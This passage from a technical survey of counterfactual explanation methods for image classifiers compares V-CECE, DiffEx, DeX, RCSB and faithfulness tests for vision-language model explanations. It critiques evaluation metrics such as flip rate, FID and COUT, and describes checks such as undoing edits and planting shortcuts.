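Spanos and colleagues tried three ways to order the edits. The "local" order uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and outputs text. Given the current picture, it picks the most sensible of the remaining edits. The "global" order ranks edits by how often the matching produces them across all images of the starting class. The third order uses this global ranking to sort only the edits produced for this photograph.

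To make an edit, one model finds the object, a second traces its outline, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 redraws the area. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests what should appear behind a deleted object, such as a wall or the road. Spanos and colleagues didn't train the generator on their datasets, because training might have taught it the same biases as the classifier and made the edits look more effective than they are.

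### What the optimality guarantee covers

The matching is guaranteed to find the edits that turn one list of objects into another with the least total change. Spanos and colleagues also state that making all of these edits is certain to change the class, since the result has the same objects as an image already in the target class. That would follow if the classifier's output depended only on the list of objects. But the edited image has the same kinds of objects in different places than in the target image, in front of the original background, and with any mistakes the generator made.

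V-CECE stops only when the label changes or the edits run out, so it fails on a photograph only when the full set of edits doesn't change the label. In the paper's own results, this happened with 11% to 15% of the photographs for one of the classifiers.

The set of edits also may not be the smallest that would change the label, as Spanos and colleagues acknowledge. On a set of room photographs, two earlier methods that report the full list of edits needed about 12 per image, while V-CECE usually stopped after two or three. Some of those may still be unnecessary, because V-CECE tests the first edit, then the first two together, then the first three, and never removes an edit. If the label changes after the fifth edit, that edit may have been enough alone, or it may have needed the other four. Applying only the fifth edit to the original photograph and querying the classifier once more would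 show which.

### A handful of queries, or seven times as many

V-CECE needs six queries for an explanation that takes five edits, including one for the original photograph, and it uses only the label the classifier returns. TIME needs about as few queries. Both methods also require the user to first sort a collection of images with the classifier, at one query per image, and V-CECE needs a list of the objects in each image as well.

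Spanos and colleagues also used Claude models as classifiers by asking them whether the car in the picture has to stop or move. A language model's answer to the same question can vary, so they queried the model seven times per image and took the majority answer. An explanation with two or three edits therefore takes 21 to 28 queries, including seven for the original photograph.

Repeating each query matters more here than in ordinary classification because the search ends at the first change of label. Suppose a model returns "stop" 80% of the time for a certain scene, and five successive edits don't change that rate. With one call per edit, the chance of at least one accidental "move" is 67%. Taking the majority of seven independent calls per edit lowers it to 16%. Unlike a single label, the split among the seven answers also shows how uncertain the model is.

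### Driving scenes

The main test used BDD100K, the driving-scene dataset on which TIME did poorly. The table gives the range over the three orderings. DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, and Swin is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Flip rate | Edits needed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.8–88.9% | 4.8–5.4 | 82–99 |
| ConvNeXt | 81.4–95.4% | 4.9–5.9 | 84–99 |
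| EfficientNet | 87.8–98.1% | 3.8–4.1 | 67–69 |
| Swin | 82.6–94.1% | 4.7–5.4 | 83–93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1–95.6% | 3.1–3.2 | 55–60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6–98.1% | 2.4–3.1 | 43–63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.5–99.8% | 3.0–3.5 | 68–71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 96.4–98.2% | 3.8–4.4 | 73–79 |

The Claude versions date from March 2024, October 2024 and February 2025, so the figures describe models well behind those of late 2026. The inpainting model dates from 2022.

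When both methods explain the same DenseNet classifier, V-CECE flips slightly more answers than TIME, which flips 81.8%, but its FID is clearly worse (82 to 99, against 51.5) and its images are less similar to the original photographs (0.55 to 0.63, against 0.77). Spanos and colleagues point out that V-CECE with Claude as the classifier beats TIME on flip rate and, for some versions, on image quality, but the TIME results in that comparison are for DenseNet.

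The lists of edits give more specific information than a redrawn street does. The most common edits for changing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from "stop" to "move" removed a car, a pole, a streetlight or a person. For Claude 3 Haiku, vegetation was among the top four, and Spanos and colleagues conclude that this model wrongly links roadside plants with stopping. An auditor can follow up on that suspicion with new photographs.

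### The survey

Spanos and colleagues showed 31 people the original scenes, all labelled "stop", followed by the picture after each edit. The participants marked the step at which they thought the label should change and said whether the picture had serious visual faults.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier's label changed | Edits until people expected it | Pictures judged visually correct |
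|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

(One passage in the paper gives 59.7% as the share of DenseNet's pictures that are faulty. The paper's table and appendix both give it as the share that are correct.)

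People expected the label to change three edits before DenseNet's did, and less than one edit before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. In one scene, a car blocks the road, and V-CECE's first edit removes it. Both people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then classify the way as clear, but DenseNet's label stays "stop" until the sixth edit, by which time a pavement and a building have disappeared and a halo has appeared.

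The survey is small, and Spanos and colleagues call its results early insights. Its design also exaggerates the gap. Each sequence ended when the classifier's label changed, so nobody could place the change after that point, and a longer sequence left more room to place it earlier. The sample also seems to have favoured long sequences. ConvNeXt's sequences averaged 7.35 edits in the survey but no more than 5.9 in the full test.

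### Different concepts, or bad painting?

Spanos and colleagues infer from these results that conventional networks don't reason with human concepts. They make the claim most strongly in their conference slides, where they write that convolutional networks and vision transformers appear to decide by "statistical dependencies" rather than by the meaning of the scene, while vision-language models are closer to people.

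The late flips can have a simpler cause. Every edit leaves some damage, and after five or six the picture may look so unlike a real street that the classifier's answer changes for no identifiable reason. Spanos and colleagues report that most classifiers became less confident as the edits accumulated, which they attribute to visual faults. Their project page calls the heavily edited end of such a sequence an "adversarial example". If accumulated damage caused the flip, the last edit before it explains nothing about how DenseNet recognises a clear road.

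Painting errors could also account for the missing early flip. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has trouble removing large objects, and one example in the paper's appendix shows a visible smudge where a big car used to be. A person would see the road as empty despite the smudge, but it may still resemble a car enough for a network trained on clean photographs to output "stop". Claude's early flips don't rule this out, because they show only that such flaws don't keep Claude from changing its answer. To tell the explanations apart, someone could make the same number of edits to irrelevant parts of the scene and count how often DenseNet's label changes.

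The prompt also told Claude to judge whether the car has to stop given its surroundings, and to pay attention to what defines each class, whereas DenseNet had only learned from labelled examples. It isn't surprising that a model instructed to apply the human criterion agrees with people more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped to paint every edit and chose the order of some, which might have favoured the Claude classifiers. There is little sign of this, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed more edits when it chose the order itself (3.10) than when the global ranking sorted them (2.44).

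The same paper provides the best evidence against a general claim that convolutional networks need more edits than Claude models before their labels change. On Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs, a small convolutional network called ResNet18 needed 2.5 to 2.6 edits on average, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.7 to 3.0. Even on the driving scenes, EfficientNet needed about as many edits as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

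Spanos and colleagues also argue that the edits for conventional networks are scattered, while those for vision-language models concentrate on a few concepts. They score each concept's importance by how consistently the edits add or remove it. The top concept's score is 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for DenseNet, but it is also 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is a vision-language model.

DenseNet probably uses something other than the objects a driver would name in these scenes, but V-CECE can't show what that is. The results for ResNet18 suggest that the problem is specific to particular classifiers and tasks, not to convolutional networks in general.

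### Ranking attributes by their effect on the score: DiffEx

V-CECE chooses its edits by comparing two images. DiffEx, from Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, starts with a long list of attributes and measures what each does to the classifier's score. A vision-language model looks at a few sample images and writes the list as a hierarchy. For faces, it might run from "mouth features" to "beard" to particular styles of beard. An editing tool based on a diffusion model then adds each attribute to N sample photographs. In the version published in 2025, Kazimi and colleagues define the influence of attribute s as

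I(s) = | average score of the edited photographs − average score of the originals |

Testing every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx searches from the top down. At each level it keeps the most influential candidates, splits them into subtypes, and drops any subtype that has no more influence than its parent. With 50 attributes and 100 photographs, testing each attribute on its own in every photograph would take 5,100 queries, or under nine minutes at ten queries a second. The user needs numeric scores from the classifier, but an edit doesn't have to change the label, so even a weak cue shows up.

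Glasses and facial hair raised an age classifier's score, while make-up and hairbands lowered it. A narrow "Balbo" beard raised the score more than a full beard did. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a collar was strong evidence for "dog", perhaps because collars were more common on the dogs in the training data. Kazimi and colleagues also found that some attributes matter mainly in combination. Changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone hardly affected the age score, but changing both lowered it a lot. A search that drops weak candidates early can easily miss such a pair.

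The published formula can also hide an attribute's influence when its effects on different photographs cancel out. If a beard raises the score by 0.3 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the averages are equal and the formula gives an influence of zero. The 2024 version averaged the size of each change instead, which would give 0.3.

In one of two user studies, 35 people saw edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an older method that trains a generator for each classifier) and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, so the result shows mainly that a caption helps. In the other study, 50 people rated how well the edits left the rest of the picture unchanged, and the average was only 3.2 out of 5 for both birds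 and faces. If an edit meant to add a beard also darkens the skin, DiffEx attributes the effect of both changes to the beard.

### Editing the embedding instead of the picture

In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (December 2025) proposed DeX, which removes a concept from an image's embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces from the image. DeX doesn't repaint the image, so it can't introduce painting errors. The encoder places images and texts in the same space, so subtracting the direction for "baby" from a photograph's embedding makes it less similar to "baby" and leaves unrelated concepts mostly unchanged.

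Baia and Cavallaro use DeX to explain why a classifier labels a photograph private. A vision-language model describes the photograph, a language model reduces the description to tags, and DeX tries removing each combination of up to three tags. Seven tags give 63 combinations. Among the removals that change the answer to "public", DeX looks for those that give high classifier confidence with a small change to the embedding, then picks three that differ from one another. For a photograph of a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency".

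It found an explanation for 99.4% of the private images in one dataset and 92% in another. Baia and Cavallaro also ran a control, which V-CECE lacks, by adding random noise to the embedding instead of removing a concept. With up to 200 attempts per image, noise changed the answer for 22% of the images in the first dataset and 46% in the second. When they required a confidence of at least 0.7 in the new answer, these shares fell to 3% and 26%. So on the second dataset, a change of label alone is weak evidence that the removed concept mattered.

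DeX needs no gradient, but it works only if the user can pass an edited embedding directly to the classifier. A customer of a commercial service can't do this, because the service accepts pictures, not embeddings.

### Testing a model's own explanation

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model why it gave an answer, and it will list the cues in words. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat these explanations as hypotheses to test. A language model extracts the visual features that the explanation cites, an image editor changes one of them, and the researchers ask the vision-language model the original question again. One model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

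The first version of the test required both the answer and the explanation to reflect every edit. A follow-up, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, September 2026), allows for redundant evidence. If a model recognises a car by its headlights and tyres, removing the headlights needn't change the answer, as long as the new explanation no longer mentions them. Before using an edit, the follow-up also checks that it changes more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and fewer than 30% of those outside it. The second limit is loose, but V-CECE has no such check.

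Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the six models tested, with 0.60 out of 1 on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. An edit counts only if both the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture. A language model judges this, and the choice of judge affects the score. In the 2025 paper, the same model scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the features and judged the replies, and 0.56 when another language model did both. Two annotators agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edits, and the judge used for the main 2026 results agreed with them on 83 of those 88.

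According to Ding and colleagues, a failure is evidence that the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour, while a pass shows only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency.

### A cue that nobody names

All of these methods can test only what someone or something has put into words, and an obvious cue is easily left out. In DeX, for example, the description of a photograph of six people around a table mentioned the people, but the tags were "dining table", "chairs", "cups" and so on, with none for people. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people is enough to make an image private in this dataset, but DeX could not test this without a tag for them.

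V-CECE's lists contain only objects, so in the driving scene where TIME removed the red lights and added motion blur, V-CECE could have tested the lights but not the blur. DiffEx can include lighting or texture if the vision-language model lists them, though Kazimi and colleagues warn that the list may miss features that matter in specialised fields such as medicine. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the model under test provides the list of cues, so the tests miss any cue that it uses but doesn't mention.

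*UNBOX* partly solves this because it doesn't start from a fixed list. It refines a written description of a class instead of editing a photograph, and when the classifier's probability for the class stops rising, the language model tries a different subject or setting. It can therefore find words that nobody proposed, as long as the language model can phrase them and the image generator can draw them. A user could add these words to the list of edits and test each one on their own picture.

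## Measuring whether the image explains the classifier

Most of the usual measures for counterfactual images come from image generation and face recognition. Of the common ones, only flip rate and COUT (a measure of how quickly the classifier's output changes) depend directly on the classifier's output for the edited image.

### What the measures compute

Flip rate counts invisible speckle and a new beard as equal successes.

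For FID, an image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features. If the originals have average features μ₁ with covariance Σ₁, and the counterfactuals have μ₂ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which covers explanations for deepfake detectors, makes the same point about FID and LPIPS: no difference means no edit, and a large difference means a ruined picture. Its remedy is to run each method at several editing strengths and compare the methods' COUT at equal FID.

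Face verification accuracy is the share of edited faces that a face-recognition network still matches to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Nearly every recent method scores close to 100%, so Jeanneret and colleagues dropped the threshold and averaged the similarity itself, a measure called face similarity. For other images, they use SimSiam similarity, which compares features from a network trained without labels. Random pairs of faces score 0.26 on face similarity and 0.43 on SimSiam similarity, while DiME's smile edits score 0.67 and 0.94. TIME's SimSiam similarity of 0.77 on driving scenes may therefore reflect a bigger change than it appears to.

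Researchers usually prefer a low number of changed attributes, but if a classifier really does rely on several correlated features, a good explanation should change all of them. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore proposed the correlation difference,

CD = Σₐ |cₐ − c′ₐ|

Here cₐ is the correlation between attribute a and the target attribute in the dataset's labels, and c′ₐ is the correlation between the changes that the method makes to them. A lower score is better. But the score compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier. If "old" and "glasses" have a correlation of 0.4 in the labels, a method that adds glasses to match that correlation gets a better score than one that leaves glasses unchanged, even when the classifier being explained is classifier A from the section on TIME, which ignores glasses.

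COUT measures how quickly the classifier's answer changes as the edit is applied. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) describes copying the changed pixels into the original image in stages, starting with those that changed most, and querying the classifier at each stage. COUT is the area under the target class's probability curve minus the area under the original class's. If there are only two classes and the target's probability runs 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 over four equal stages, the areas are 0.8 and 0.2, and COUT is 0.6. If the target's probability stays at 0 until the last stage and then jumps to 1, COUT is −0.75. A user who can see the classifier's scores can compute COUT with a few queries. However, a correct explanation of a classifier that responds to overall lighting would get a low COUT, while a small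 adversarial patch could get a high one.

### Good scores for a poor explanation

The invisible edit described earlier, which moved each pixel by about 1.5 brightness levels, would probably get nearly perfect scores for flip rate, FID and similarity. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that, in tests on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, the usual measures often rated tiny, adversarial-like changes as good.

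ACE's intermediate images are a less extreme case. Jeanneret and colleagues scored the attacked images before filtering and repainting, when they still contained unnatural artefacts. For smiles on CelebA, these images flipped 99.8% of the classifier's answers, more than DiME's finished explanations did. They also had a better FID (1.87 against 3.17) and face similarity (about 0.87 against 0.73), and changed slightly fewer attributes. Only their correlation difference was clearly worse, at 3.05 against 2.30.

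ACE's last step repaints only the areas that changed most (inpainting). In the TIME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE with and without this step for smiles on CelebA-HQ, and the comparison shows how strongly FID depends on unedited pixels.

| Method | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, with inpainting | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 95.0% |
| TIME | 10.98 | 23.8 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
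| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 97.0% |
| ACE, without inpainting | 26.1 | 36.8 | 0.80 | 95.7% |

Inpainting lowers ACE's FID from 26.1 to 3.21, moving it from last place to first, mainly because most of each finished picture is an untouched photograph. The drop therefore doesn't show how much more realistic the new smile looks. Restoring the background is still useful, since it removes changes that might distract the user.

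Split FID is meant to reduce this bias. It compares counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the originals in the other half, so it never compares a picture with its own source. Inpainted pictures keep some of their advantage because they still consist mostly of real pixels. Luu and colleagues add that the result depends on how researchers divide the photographs.

Human ratings don't solve the problem either, because the participants in the FreeMCG study and the V-CECE survey judged the pictures and couldn't see what the classifier relied on.

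### FID when only successful flips count

Researchers usually compute FID only on the edited images that changed the classifier's answer. If one method changes the answer for 45% of photographs and another for 98%, their scores come from different sets of photographs, and the first method may have succeeded only on the easy ones.

Jeanneret and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared DiME with DiVE, an older method that searches a generator's latent codes. DiVE's published FID for smiles was 29.4, and 97.3% of its faces kept their identity. The DiVE paper didn't report a flip rate, so Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed the images and found that only 44.6% changed the classifier's decision. Allowing 100 optimisation steps raised the flip rate to 92.0%, but the FID worsened to 36.8 and only 73.4% of the faces kept their identity.

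FID also tends to be higher when it is calculated on fewer pictures. In TIME's tests on 1,000 faces, the weakest setting flipped 301 answers and had an FID of 35.3. A stronger setting flipped 871 and had an FID of 21.7, although it changed each face much more. A low flip rate can therefore lower FID by leaving out difficult photographs, or raise it by leaving too few pictures. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that FID values are not a useful guide when flip rates differ widely.

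The DiME paper evaluates each ablation variant on the same number of successful pictures and averages the results over ten draws. This corrects for sample size, but a variant that succeeds only on easy photographs is still scored only on those. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs whose classification both methods changed, and report separately how many each method failed on.

Even the corrected FID doesn't show whether the classifier had any influence. The variant of DiME that ignored the classifier scored 53.2, compared with 50.2 for the full method.

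### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on image quality and keeping changes small. They turn three of Swartout and Moore's 1993 requirements for explanations of expert systems into measures for counterfactual images.

Fidelity means that the change is plausible and that the classifier responds to it robustly. They measure it in two ways:

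- The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip a copy of the classifier. The copy learns from the original's answers but starts from different random weights, so an edit that exploits one network's exact weights should fail on it.
- The dominant rate checks whether the edits change the feature that mostly drives the classifier. It divides how often they change that feature by how often the feature really outweighs its competitor.

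To be understandable, an edit must change few features. Its sparsity is 1 − average(|Δ|)/max(|Δ|), where Δ lists how much each feature changed and the average leaves out the largest entry. For example, changes of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give a sparsity of 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83.

Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough information to act on. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the feature changes of two counterfactuals made from the same photograph, so two copies of the same edit score 0.

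Another test is whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers reviews them, and the classifier is retrained on the user's corrections. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, errors fall from 40% to 30%, so the gain is 25%. The results below are for two classifiers with planted shortcuts. In the first dataset, smiling faces tended to carry a copyright tag. In the second, tissue samples with tumours came from a different hospital than healthy ones.

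| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, with copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Tumour, with hospital | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

DiME had by far the highest flip rate on the tumour classifier, but its pictures made that classifier slightly worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate and improved the classifier the most. These results are strong evidence against ranking methods by flip rate.

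The non-adversarial rate is less independent because, as with SCE-LITE-HQ, both the search and the test use copies of the classifier, which favours SCE. The gain doesn't have this problem, because it depends on whether the repaired classifier makes fewer mistakes.

Someone who can only query a classifier can estimate the non-adversarial rate by training a copy on its answers, if they have enough photographs. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) instead uses a committee of other classifiers trained on the same dataset, and calls their agreement a cheap but imperfect substitute for human judgement. Its score is the share of edited pictures on which the committee and the classifier agree. They would usually agree on an unedited photograph too, so the score means little without the flip rate.

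### True and false counterfactuals

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) call a counterfactual true if it changes the feature that defines the class, and false if it changes the classifier's answer without changing that feature. If dimmer lighting makes the classifier label a young face "old", the picture is a false counterfactual, because the person is still young. But the picture may accurately explain a faulty classifier.

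The method shows pairs of pictures to a teacher, which may be a person or a program with access to the right answers. False counterfactuals go into the training data with their original label, and the classifier trains again. When a control teacher sorted the pictures at random, the classifier fell to chance level, so the improvement comes from the feedback, not just the extra pictures.

A teacher can't always tell whether a false counterfactual shows a shortcut or an adversarial pattern. Classifiers with known shortcuts make this easier, because the researchers know which cue should change. Besides the copyright tag and the hospital, Bender, Delzer and colleagues used grey squares whose background brightness matched the class, blond hair that correlated with gender, and ovarian follicles whose size correlated with their growth stage.

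Accuracy here is the average over four groups: each class with and without the shortcut. With ACE as the explainer, accuracy on the smile classifier rose from 51.4% to 79.4%, almost the same as with SCE. But ACE brought no improvement on the squares or the tumours, while SCE raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares and from 55.3% to 78.7% on the tumours. A method that finds a small tag in a corner can therefore miss a shortcut that covers the whole picture.

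Neither of these 2025 papers tested TIME, Global Counterfactual Directions, FreeMCG or V-CECE. A user could test one of these methods by training a classifier on faces with a planted tag, confirming that adding the tag alone changes the classifier's prediction, and giving the method access only to the classifier's outputs. If the counterfactuals leave the tag unchanged, the method can miss that kind of cue. If they change the tag, the method can find it in that classifier but may still miss an unknown shortcut in a commercial one.

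### Undoing the edit

The most direct way to check a counterfactual is to restore parts of the original image and query the classifier again. Suppose a counterfactual labelled "old" adds wrinkles, glasses and a darker background. Each of these three changes can be kept or undone, which gives 2³ = 8 versions. The user has normally queried the original and the full edit already, so only six new queries are needed.

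Undoing one region at a time saves queries but can give the wrong answer. The table leaves out the background, which has no effect here, and adds a classifier C that requires both wrinkles and glasses.

| Edits kept | A: wrinkles | B: wrinkles or glasses | C: wrinkles and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | young | young | young |
| Wrinkles | old | old | young |
| Glasses | young | old | young |
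| Both | old | old | old |

For classifier B, undoing either edit leaves the label at "old", so a user who tried only these two versions might conclude that neither edit matters. Also testing the edits separately shows that each is enough. Ten regions give 1,024 versions, which take less than two minutes to test at ten queries a second. A heatmap such as BB-LIG could suggest which regions to test first.

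If the classifier still labels the edited picture "old" after the user removes the glasses, the glasses weren't necessary for that flip. If it also still labels the original "young" after the user adds only the glasses, they weren't enough either, and an explanation that credits them alone has failed.

If pasting the original skin back restores the label "young", something in that area mattered, but not necessarily the wrinkles. The generator may also have changed the skin's colour or added an adversarial pattern. Or the edited face may be so close to the border between the classes that restoring almost anything would change the label back. Scores help with this because they show how much each region contributes. Pasting can also leave seams that affect the answer, so the test is worth repeating with blended edges.

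Some changes aren't confined to a region that the user could restore. Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that features can't be separated by location when they overlap, for example when one of them is global. A general shift in lighting overlaps with everything else in the picture, and the user would have to reverse it across the whole image.

### A second classifier and other random seeds

Undoing an edit tests only one picture. To find out whether the method responds to the classifier at all, the user can run the same pipeline on a second classifier known to rely on something else. This second classifier can run on the user's own computer, where queries are free.

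If the two sets of pictures are the same, the method has failed to show a difference that the user knows exists, and the changes probably come from the generator or the photographs. TIME would fail this test on classifiers A and B with the collection described earlier, because the two classifiers label each photograph in it identically. The test needs a second classifier that relies on different features, since two classifiers that rely on the same features should produce similar pictures.

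Getting different pictures for A and B shows that the classifier has some influence, but it doesn't show that either set has the right features. FreeMCG's estimated directions for A and B differ slightly, but both add glasses. The difference between the pictures also has to be larger than the variation between two runs on the same classifier, which is one reason to repeat the pipeline with other random seeds.

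Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME five times per face and found an average LPIPS distance of 0.213 between the results, compared with 0.044 for DiVE. They presented the variety as an advantage, since varied pictures can reveal several weaknesses. A year later, in the ACE paper, they noted that some of it came from parts of the picture that shouldn't change, such as the background.

If grey hair appears in one run and glasses in the next, neither picture alone is enough to identify the main reason for the classifier's answer. Both may still be valid, and the user can check each by undoing the change. If grey hair appears every time, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. But a generator that always draws old people with grey hair would produce the same result, so consistency doesn't show that the classifier uses hair colour.

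The number of queries needed for repeated runs depends on the method. Five runs of FreeMCG take 20,000 to 50,000 queries. TIME's editing step is deterministic, so the user would have to retrain the embeddings with a new seed. Retraining can reuse the classifier's stored labels, so each repeat adds only a few queries.

### Restricting the edit to one region

Sobieski and colleagues propose choosing which region to change before editing the image, so that there are fewer changes to separate afterwards. In their opening example, an existing method turns a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by changing its head, its feathers, the branch and the photograph's copyright caption. They instead make one counterfactual that changes only the head and another that changes only the body.

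If R is a mask with 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside, the counterfactual x′ must satisfy

(1 − R) ⊙ x′ = (1 − R) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Everything outside the region therefore stays identical to the original x. Their method, RCSB, fills the region with a generator trained to turn pictures with missing parts directly into complete ones. The region can come from a heatmap, from a program that outlines a named object, or from the user's own drawing. In one example, changing either a cat's paws or its snout was enough for the classifier to call it a tiger.

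For zebras and sorrel horses, RCSB flipped between 94.7% and 99.7% of the classifier's answers, with an FID between 8.0 and 13.0, compared with 33.1 for DVCE. Part of that improvement again comes from the untouched pixels.

Sobieski and colleagues say that restricting the change to one region makes it certain that the new prediction depends on the changed feathers or head. They are right about the location, since nothing else differs, but the restriction doesn't show whether colour, texture or an adversarial detail within the region was responsible.

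A flipped answer doesn't show that the repainted region mattered for the original answer. When randomly assigned shapes covering 10% to 20% of the picture replaced the chosen regions, RCSB still flipped 87.6% of the answers for zebras and horses, and about 97% for two pairs of cat classes. The RCSB paper presents this as evidence of the method's versatility. It also means that a strong enough search can change the answer by painting something almost anywhere, so a user should try several regions before drawing a conclusion from one.

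RCSB needs the classifier's gradient at each of its 100 steps and for its standard heatmap, Integrated Gradients. Replacing that heatmap with one made by covering parts of the picture, which needs only queries, lowered the flip rate for zebras and horses from 97.4% to 86.0%. Queries alone are therefore enough to choose the region fairly well, but RCSB still needs the gradient to fill it.

Researchers also disagree about which generator to use. Sobieski and colleagues object to Stable Diffusion, which TIME and V-CECE use, because it was trained on about 5 billion pictures and may draw features that an ImageNet classifier, trained on about 1 million, has never seen. They prefer a generator trained on the classifier's own data, but a customer of a commercial service doesn't have that data. A deployed classifier will also receive unfamiliar pictures, so an auditor may want to know how it responds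 to them.

A user who can only query the classifier can still apply the restriction. They can choose a region with ReX or by hand, have an inpainting model redraw it, and query the classifier with the result. Or they can take a finished counterfactual from any method, restore the original image outside the region, and use one query to check whether the classifier still gives the new label. If it doesn't, the cause may lie elsewhere in the image, or the generator may not have drawn the right change in that region.
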